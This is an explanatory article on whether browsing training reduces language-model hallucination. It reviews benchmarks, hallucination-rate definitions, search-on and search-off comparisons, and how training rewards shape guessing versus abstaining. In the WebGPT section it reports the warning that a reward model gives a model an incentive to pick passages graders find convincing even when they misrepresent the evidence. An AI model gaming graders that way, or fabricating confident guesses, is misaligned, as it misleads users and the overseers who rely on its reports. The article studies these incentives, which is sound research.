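# Whether training language models on web-browsing tasks reduces hallucination

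## What browsing training is and how hallucination is counted

A language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time, based on how probable each piece is given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, then to follow instructions and answer questions. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or fabricate, which means they state as fact something that is false or that their sources do not support. They can also abstain by declining to answer or saying they do not know.

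Many developers now add browsing training, a stage in which the model answers questions by searching for and reading web pages. A model that searches over several steps before answering is called a search agent. Some evidence suggests that models with browsing training hallucinate less. Testing this requires some care about what the models practised and how testers count their errors.

### From memory to a browsing session

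A model without tools answers a factual question from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights have no index that returns a blank when a fact is missing. Models almost always spell correctly because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can reproduce it only if the date appeared often enough in its training text. If it did not, the model can still generate a date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong.

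A model tested with the browser on can use the web while it answers, whereas one tested with the browser off, which researchers also call closed-book, has only its weights. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason without tools and another to search. In one example, both copies were asked where the singer behind the women's perfume Curious was born. The copy without search named Beyoncé and answered Houston. The other searched for the perfume and received an encyclopedia passage that named Britney Spears. It then searched for Spears's birthplace, and the next passage gave McComb, Mississippi. It ran an unnecessary third search, on McComb itself, before answering correctly.

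An ordinary computer program runs this loop. When the model marks part of its output as a search query, the program pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine, adds the results to the text the model is continuing, and lets it resume. The session ends when the model marks a final answer or reaches its action limit. Jin and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, and each search returned three passages.

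Each training session was scored with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The score was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to make the choices in successful sessions more likely. The model searched more often as training went on. Exact matching can reject correct answers, though. When asked for the title of Weezer's first album, the model correctly answered "Weezer" but scored 0 because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album".

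The pasted passages sit in the same sequence as the model's own words, but Jin and colleagues excluded them when adjusting the weights. Training therefore changed how the model wrote queries, reasoned and answered, without pushing it to reproduce the pages. The model can still learn some facts this way, since it restates what it has read, but it is mostly practising a procedure. This matters for whether any benefit would last once the model can no longer browse. Excluding the passages from the weight updates also raised the share of test questions the model answered correctly, from 34.3% to 43.1% on average.

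A model that searches can still hallucinate. In another example, the model had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the series *Bonanza*. It found that the actor was Ray Teal, then ran the same search twice without success. Its next query included the name of the director Sam Peckinpah, which does not appear in any of the earlier passages the researchers print. The model then stated that Peckinpah's film *The Wild Bunch* starred both men and gave Peckinpah as its answer. The correct answer was Louis King.

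Training setups that use the live web have more parts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026) describes tasks that consist of a question, a reference answer and two tools. The search tool returns addresses, titles and snippets of about 200 characters. The browse tool opens a page as text and can look for a phrase inside it. The reward is still 1 or 0. An exact match earns 1, a missing or overlong answer earns 0, and a second model judges the rest, using examples that teach it to reject hedged answers. Reflection dropped questions that a model could answer without the tools and those whose solution lay on pages its search tool could not reach. To the extent that these filters work, the remaining questions can be answered by searching but not from the model's memory.

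Other developers vary the reward. *ABSeeker* (2026), a paper on search agents, describes scoring only the final answer as the usual practice. It adds scores for individual steps so that useful finds in failed sessions are not wasted. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives an attempt a positive reward only if at least two tool calls succeeded, so a correct answer from memory earns nothing.

### Browsing, navigating and merely having a search tool

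In navigation training, by contrast, the model clicks, types and fills in forms on websites to complete a task, such as a purchase. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this work under web interfaces, separately from "deep research", in which an agent gathers and combines information. The benchmark *VeriWeb* (2025) similarly separates information-seeking tasks from interaction-centred ones.

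The rewards differ as well. In *Weblica* (2026), the agent clicks at pixel positions, types, scrolls and moves back and forth between pages, and a judge model decides from the screenshots and actions whether it completed the task. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also uses a judge's verdict of success or failure. *WebGym* (2026) trained an agent with a 0-or-1 reward for success, which raised its success rate from 26.2% to 42.9%. The agent got better at completing tasks on websites, but this is not evidence about hallucination, since an agent can fill in a form correctly without asserting anything about the world.

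Training a model to click through web pages counts as browsing training when the model reads the pages in order to answer questions, as it does in two examples from 2025. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to click, type, scroll and switch tabs on Wikipedia to answer questions from the same collections that *Search-R1* used. The training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, in this case about 5,300 browsing sessions generated with the larger model GPT-4.1. A second round added the model's own successful attempts. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on tasks that involved searching, clicking and scrolling. A grading model scored the responses against known answers or, for open-ended tasks, against a list of criteria.

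A developer can also give a model a search tool without changing its weights. Jin and colleagues compared this approach with training, testing both on seven sets of questions. The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.1% correctly from memory. It reached 20.6% with Search-o1, a method that instructs the model to search but does not train it to do so. It reached 30.4% when the researchers fetched passages for each question and added them to its prompt. Training with search raised its score to 38.5%. Reinforcement learning on the same training questions without search raised it to 27.1%, so part of the gain from training does not depend on search. Without training, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters did better with the search tool than the 7B model, scoring 25.5%. Training raised its score to 32.5%.

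These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how many of the failures were fabrications. But they show that access to web pages, practice in searching and practice in answering each affect the score, so a comparison that changes all three at once cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Three claims in one

The statement that browsing training reduces hallucination contains three claims:

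1. Models trained to browse fabricate less with the browser on.
2. They also fabricate less with the browser off.
3. The gain comes from browsing training and not from general capability, meaning whatever a model's scores on many unrelated benchmarks have in common.

The browser-on claim is the easiest to support but the least informative, because it could be true merely because the answer was on the page. One check is evidence-blocked search, in which search works but the testers have removed the pages that contain the answer. Being good at finding answers doesn't help on this test, but a model that has become more careful should abstain.

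The browser-off claim requires transfer, an effect of training in a setting other than the one trained on. It could be false even if the browser-on claim were true of every model, because practice at looking things up may not help a model when it cannot browse.

Testing whether browsing training reduces hallucination requires models that differ only in that training, and companies seldom release such models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and also worked on reducing hallucinations when they rely on internal knowledge. If one of these models fabricates less than its predecessor, with the browser on or off, either or both of these efforts could be responsible, as could general improvements in the newer model.

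### Counting errors in short answers

Hallucination is easiest to count on questions with one short answer. SimpleQA, a widely used set introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 such questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged wrong answer still counts as incorrect, while advice to look the answer up counts as not attempted. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models had got it wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA run higher than in everyday use. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are faulty.

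People use the term "hallucination rate" for at least three different figures computed from such grades. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones (a grade SimpleQA does not use), *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions.

- Wrong answers as a share of all questions: *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). This is how often somebody who asks a question gets a false answer.
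- Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions: *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*). This is how far to distrust an answer once the model has given one.
- Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly: *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). This is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to produce the right one.

The table applies them to four models on SimpleQA with the browser off. The first two rows use results that OpenAI published in August 2025 for o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, along with abstention figures it added a month later. The other two rows come from the 2024 tests by Wei and colleagues.

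| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 1% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 75% | 20% | 79% | 21% |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini have similar accuracy, with the older o4-mini slightly ahead, but they differ widely in fabrication. Of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 75 wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26, almost entirely because the newer model abstained more often. Accuracy and fabrication need separate measurements because a scoreboard that gave only the percentage right would not show this change. Such scoreboards also reward guessing, since an abstention earns nothing. When the newer model did attempt an answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

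The choice of rate reverses the ranking of the two older models. Claude 3 Haiku gave a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o, but a larger share of its attempts were wrong.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which gave models without tools 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions told the model to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, current since October 2026, uses the same definition but omits questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. On its results page, Gemini 4 Argon has the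 lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

This rate is easy to misread because its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 20 right and abstains on 60, so its rate is 25%. The second gets 70 right and abstains on 10, so its rate is 67%, even though users of both would get wrong answers equally often. The problem becomes severe when models can browse, because search turns many failures into correct answers and leaves the hardest questions in the denominator.

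A model that always abstained would never hallucinate by any of these measures, but it would be useless. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models in their first round scored above zero, so a model that always abstained, which would score 0, would have placed fourth.

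### Counting errors in long answers

A biography or research report contains dozens of statements, so it can't be graded simply as right or wrong. Testers instead use a claim-level rate, the share of individual factual claims that are false. OpenAI calculated this rate using questions from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts. A grading model, o3, first listed every relevant factual claim in an answer. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

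For conversations typical of ChatGPT users, the company also reported a response-level rate, the share of responses with at least one major false claim. This rate can be much higher than the claim-level rate. If every response makes twenty claims and one is badly wrong, the claim-level rate is 5% and the response-level rate is 100%. A model can lower its claim-level rate by adding safe, obvious statements, and its response-level rate by writing less.

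Both figures also depend on the grading model. People who independently assessed claims from those conversations agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did, but small differences between models are still hard to interpret. A grader that looks claims up itself can also pass a correct statement with an invented source, because it checks whether the claim is true, not whether the model found it on the page it cites.

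## What reading web pages contributes by itself

Researchers can isolate the effect of the browser by giving one model the same questions with search on and with search off. The weights are the same in both runs, so training cannot explain a difference in errors. Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling a model that had not been trained to search to do so. Its accuracy barely changed, but they did not count fabrications. Search has a much larger effect on commercial models using the live web, though it removes some kinds of error far more reliably than others.

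### How a page prevents a fabrication

In the perfume example, the copy of the model that could search answered correctly because it searched instead of answering from memory, found a page that contained the answer, picked out the right fact, and added nothing that the page did not support. Fabrication can occur at any of these steps.

A model that can choose when to search may not search at all. It needs some sign that it does not know the answer, and a half-learned fact may not provide one. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models the same short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more often on the real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, enough that a guess might be right, whereas an invented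 item leaves none. They studied abstention, not the decision to search, but a model that guesses instead of abstaining for this reason would probably also guess instead of searching.

A search can also lead to the wrong page, or the tool may be unable to open the right one. Fan and colleagues note that the models they tested could not open PDFs linked in search results, so much of the research literature was unavailable to them. In other cases the query already contains the mistake, as in the Peckinpah example.

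The model can still take the wrong fact from the right page. If the passage on Britney Spears had also named the town where she grew up, the model could have given that town as her birthplace. It can also ignore the page. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, four models used between 25% and 32% of the documents that their searches returned and that supported the correct answer. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. Some of the unused documents may have been redundant because the agent already had the answer, but the figure is low for systems designed to read documents.

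Finally, a model can cite the right source and add a detail that the source lacks. In one error that Fan and colleagues print, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but stated that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires that the answers not change over time.

Some tests examine only this last step. They give the model a text and check whether its output stays faithful to it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes one such series, which the company Vectara has run since 2023. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to the model's prompt.) The tasks include summarising, answering questions and turning data into prose. Vectara later introduced a harder set of documents because so many models had similar scores at the top of the original ranking. Leading models had evidently become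 good at staying within a supplied text, at least on the original documents. When browsing, a model must also find the text and decide which parts matter.

### HalluHard: one model, search on and off

By 2026 the short questions in SimpleQA were too easy for this purpose. Fan and colleagues point out that a version of GPT-4o with web search answers 90% of them correctly and GPT-5 with search about 95%. Since a few of the questions are themselves faulty, that leaves almost no errors to study. Their own benchmark, HalluHard, therefore has 950 opening questions in four fields where obscure details matter:

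- 250 legal questions, most of them from an earlier study of legal research tools and the rest modelled on past bar exams;
- 250 research questions written from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them papers with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000;
- 250 medical questions written from published clinical guidelines;
- 200 programming questions in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

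Each opening question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the model's first two answers, a second model reads the exchange and writes a natural follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. The later turns matter because a model may build on mistakes in its earlier answers. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer appeared again later.

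An automated judge then checks the answers. It first extracts individual cited claims. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times and opens some of the pages and PDFs it finds, so that it can compare the claim with the full text rather than just a search snippet. It then judges whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

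In the instructions for legal claims, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail the reference, and a claim with several parts fails if the source supports only some of them. Statements where the model admits uncertainty do not count as hallucinations. To test the judge, the researchers had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge matched the students' consensus on 97% of the references but only 88% of the verdicts about content. The students agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both references and content.

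Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for software packages, functions and options that do not exist. If a response contains even one invented function, the whole response counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues ran two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, both ways. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages of claims for the first three fields and of responses for programming.

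| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. That drop is larger than the 20-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model of the same generation, when neither can search. Search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate by a little over a quarter. Neither model was retrained between the runs with and without search, so a model can fabricate far less without any change to its weights.

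Search did not help in two cases, which the averages don't show. With search on, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on the legal questions, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, where the same tool halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors. With at most 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses per model, differences of two or three points could be chance, so these results are better read as no improvement than as harm. They are still evidence against the idea that search reduces fabrication everywhere.

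HalluHard probably overstates how useful the browser is in ordinary conversation. With search off, a model has to produce exact citations from memory, which is unusually hard, and the judge examines only claims that carry a citation. Models do much better from memory when they write long factual answers on well-documented topics and don't have to cite sources. Fan and colleagues themselves note that the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on the LongFact questions without browsing.

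The comparison is also less controlled after the first turn. The follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier answers, so the runs with search on and search off share only their opening questions. This should not produce a 30-point difference.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

In Fan and colleagues' results for the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% when search was on, and the share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported claims from 73.8% to 51.6%. Faulty references include real papers cited with the wrong details as well as invented papers, so the models invented papers less often than these figures suggest.

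The two kinds overlap because a claim whose source does not exist usually also counts as unsupported. Subtracting the faulty references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but say more than it supports. This divides every 100 claims into three groups.

| Model | Search | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Correct reference, supported claim |
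|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | off | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | on | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking's faulty references fell from 28 to 6 per 100 claims, but it attached unsupported claims to real papers almost as often as before. Because many more of its references were correct, the share of correctly referenced claims that lacked support still fell, from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

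A list of search results is often enough to get a reference right, because it shows the title and perhaps the author and year. Getting the content right requires opening the source and reading the relevant part. Fan and colleagues similarly explain the errors models make from memory by noting that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings may appear only in its full text. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, which the models often could not open. They think this likely explains why search helped Claude more. If so, part of the difference between the models comes from which pages they chose rather than how carefully they read them.

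Search removed most of the invented papers but left many of the unsupported claims about real papers, which are harder for readers to catch. A reader can expose an invented paper by looking up its title, but has to find and read the relevant passage to catch an unsupported claim.

### What search agents know before they search

When a model with search on gives a correct answer, it may have learned the answer from a page, or already known it and used the page to confirm it. HalluHard cannot distinguish these cases. *LiveBrowseComp* was designed to, but it measures accuracy rather than fabrication.

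The researchers began with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing sessions. A typical question gives a chain of obscure clues and asks for the name of what they describe, such as a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The researchers gave each model four attempts at each question, without any tools. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese-language counterpart, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%.

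These scores are generous because a question counted as correct if any of four attempts was right, and the models were instructed to make their best guess when uncertain. A user who asked once would get a correct answer less often. Still, even without browsing, the models could answer some of the questions meant to measure it.

From memory alone, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax rose by 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek by 49.4 points to 69.8%. A ranking based only on scores with tools would not show how much more DeepSeek gained from search.

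The agents' searches are consistent with this. The researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had read, and the share passed 60% later in the sessions. The agents also settled many BrowseComp questions within a few steps, which suggests that they already suspected the answer and searched to check it.

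Searching to test a guess is a sensible protection against fabrication, and people who know a subject also do it. It works only if the agent gives up the guess when it finds no support.

### Search with the answer pages removed

Evidence-blocked search creates that situation. The researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents, each labeled by whether it helps answer the question. They deleted the documents that supported the correct answers, leaving only those that were irrelevant or misleadingly similar to the question's topic.

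All six models scored lower than they had without tools. On average, the share of questions they got right in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, which had scored highest from memory, scored only 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure of the agents, arguing that a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer. In this interpretation, misleading documents lead the agents to abandon correct answers they already had.

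The result is ambiguous for hallucination because the published scores do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. An agent that has a correct hunch, searches for support, finds none and cautiously declines to answer scores zero, the same as an agent that fabricates by picking a false answer from a misleading document.

Some of the 20-point drop may come from abstention, because the instructions differed between conditions. The prompt without tools told the models to commit to their best answer, while the default search prompt, which most of the models received, told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed these instructions would guess more readily without tools than with search, so its accuracy would fall with search even if the misleading documents had no effect. However, agents that ran out of steps or space were asked for a final answer,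 which put some pressure on them to guess. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop comes from caution and how much from fabrication.

The experiment shows, more narrowly, that models that could often guess a correct answer from memory rarely gave it when a search failed to confirm it. They needed pages that supported the answer to score well on the ordinary benchmark, and in many cases they may also have needed a guess to know what to look for.

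### Questions too recent to remember

Another way to take memory out of the test is to ask about things that happened after the models were trained. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The researchers left out major events that models might have picked up quickly. One question leads to an eight-minute film released in March 2026 and identifies one of its production companies with a clue about a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. Reviewers removed any question that could be answered from older pages.

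Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the recent questions. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% across their attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop from BrowseComp ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score, almost 17 points below GLM 5.1, but it scored higher than GLM 5.1 on the recent questions.

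To check whether the recent questions were simply harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped write them and could use only web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the recent ones, and spent about as long on each set. Memory is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the drop, though perhaps not all of it, because the models relied on a single search service that may have trouble finding obscure pages only weeks old. Memory can also help without supplying the final answer, since a model that recognises one clue can better target its search for the next.

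### Why a browser-on improvement is not evidence of training

When a new model and its predecessor both have a browser and the new one fabricates less, browsing training is only one possible reason. The new model could also know more, so its guesses are right more often and a quick search confirms them. Or the company could have improved the search tool, for example by letting it open PDFs.

These explanations are hard to separate in the HalluHard results. Without search, Opus 4.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 Thinking, 60.0% against 53.8%. With search, its rate is lower, 30.2% against 38.2%, so it gains more from search. Better browsing training at Anthropic could explain the larger gain. Opus 4.5's preference for encyclopedic pages may also account for some of it, and that preference could come from training or from the search service behind each model.

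Testing one model with search on and off rules out differences in training, so it cannot measure what training contributes. A large gain from search might mean that the model is skilled at searching or that the answers were easy to find. Jin and colleagues found that training made search much more useful, but they measured only accuracy. Only a comparison of models with and without that training can show whether it also reduces fabrication.

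## What the training rewards: searching, guessing or admitting ignorance

Training can reduce fabrication by making a model better at finding answers, or by making it more likely to abstain when it has none. How the training scores each attempt largely determines which of these a developer gets.

### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison of a model trained to browse with the same model without that training. The researchers connected GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to a text-only browser. The model typed commands to search with Bing, follow links, scroll, find a phrase on a page or quote a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

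People recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of themselves answering questions with the same browser, which the model learned to imitate through supervised fine-tuning. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. People also made about 21,500 comparisons, in which they read two answers to the same question, along with the quoted passages, and chose the better one. Nakano and colleagues used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

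OpenAI tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Human graders judged 75% of WebGPT's answers true and 54% both true and informative. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures at every model size tested. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 said you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT said you might cut yourself and people might be angry with you.

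WebGPT did not achieve this improvement by declining to answer more often. With one of the two prompts that Nakano and colleagues tried, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which TruthfulQA counts as a true response. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer and still gave a larger share of true responses. GPT-3 must therefore have answered more than 25% of all the questions falsely, which is about half of those it attempted.

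The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. Unlike GPT-3, WebGPT had a browser, demonstrations and a reward model to choose among 64 attempts. Bing had already filtered out many poor sources, and the demonstrators had instructions to rely on trustworthy ones. The grading also differed, since an automatic metric scored GPT-3's answers. Nakano and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could not have operated the browser without training, because it did not know the commands. But they could have separated the effects of the pages and the training by pasting relevant passages into GPT-3's prompt, as Jin and colleagues later did with Qwen.

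TruthfulQA is also a weak test for invented details, because its questions target errors that many people make. Nakano and colleagues thought that WebGPT probably hallucinated less than GPT-3 in long answers as well, but they did not test this directly because their graders found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Most of the false statements they found in WebGPT's answers were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

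That difficulty also affects the training, because a reward model trained on people's choices can reward only what those people notice. The graders judged whether the quoted passages supported an answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer is true. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives a model an incentive to pick passages that graders will find convincing, even if the passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

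### Imitating answers the model does not know

WebGPT's training began with imitation. In April 2023 John Schulman, who had co-led the project, argued in a public lecture at Berkeley that imitation can itself cause hallucination. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The news site The Decoder reports his example, a training question that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model already associates the film with the title *Solo*, imitating the correct answer teaches it to answer from what it has learned. If it has never encountered the title, imitating the same correct answer teaches it to fabricate specific answers.

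The person writing the examples can't avoid this by being careful, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes this argument at greater length and adds that a model might just memorise the new fact, which would do no harm. The harm comes from generalisation, which is the purpose of the training. Similarly, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model will be overconfident if it imitates someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident if it imitates someone who knows less.

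The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models trained only by imitation hallucinated less than models that then received reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model.

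The argument also applies less to browsing, because a browsing demonstration includes the page as well as the answer. Goldberg considers imitation effective for tasks in which the answer should rest on a supplied text rather than the model's memory. If the Han Solo example included a search and a page naming the film, the model would practise taking a title from a page, whether or not it already knew the title.

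The problem could return if the demonstrator relied on knowledge that was not on the pages. BrowserAgent learned by imitating GPT-4.1's browsing sessions. If GPT-4.1 typed a name from memory into a query in those sessions, the smaller model would have practised producing a name without a source. The Peckinpah error began with such a query, although the model that made it was trained with reinforcement learning.

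Schulman proposed training the model on examples of admitting uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg agrees, reasoning that invented answers are usually wrong and will eventually earn bad scores. This works only if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention, but the usual outcome reward gives both a score of 0.

### When a guess pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. That is more than 0, and so better than abstaining, whenever

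*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

Guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% when it loses 3 and 90% when it loses 9. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. OpenAI proves this last case more generally: if a test gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

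OpenAI directs the argument mainly at benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones it examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes that each question state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can abstain when its confidence is too low. But the proof covers any right-or-wrong scoring rule, including the outcome rewards in search training. OpenAI notes that a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

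Training can push a model towards guessing even if the model never calculates these odds. The search-training studies discussed below all use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose that 16 attempts at a question include two lucky guesses, ten wrong guesses and four abstentions. Training makes the lucky guesses more likely and discourages each abstention as much as each wrong guess. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score 0, and the model doesn't learn anything from the question, including that it should have abstained.

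The choice of training questions can strengthen this effect. *Rufus-Air* describes giving the model eight attempts at each candidate question and keeping only the questions it answered correctly one to three times. This is efficient, since the model would have learned nothing from the 15.5% of questions it never solved. But it also left only questions the model had some chance of answering, so training contained few cases in which abstaining was clearly right.

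Some evidence suggests that the effect spreads beyond the training tasks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that right-or-wrong rewards often make reasoning models worse at judging their own confidence and raise the rate of incorrect answers in other subject areas. It proposes having the model state its confidence with each answer, then subtracting from the reward the square of the gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. The model can still guess, but it scores best if it states its actual chance of being right.

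### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the penalty and the browser interact. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly from memory. When it can search, 70% of its searches succeed, and it answers correctly after 80% of those. After a failed search it is right only 10% of the time, which is below its overall rate from memory because questions that searches fail to answer tend to be obscure. Suppose also that the model can tell whether a search has succeeded.

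With no penalty for wrong answers, the model always answers. With the browser on, it gets 56% of all questions right after successful searches and another 3% by guessing after failed ones, so it is wrong 41% of the time. With the browser off, it is wrong 80% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it answers only if it has a better than even chance of being right. It therefore abstains after every failed search and is wrong 14% of the time with the browser on. With the browser off, it abstains on every question, so it is never wrong. The table also shows results for two other penalties.

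| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance needed to answer | Browser on: right / wrong / abstained | Browser off: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 59% / 41% / 0% | 20% / 80% / 0% |
| 0.2 | above 17% | 56% / 14% / 30% | 20% / 80% / 0% |
| 1 | above 50% | 56% / 14% / 30% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| 5 | above 83% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

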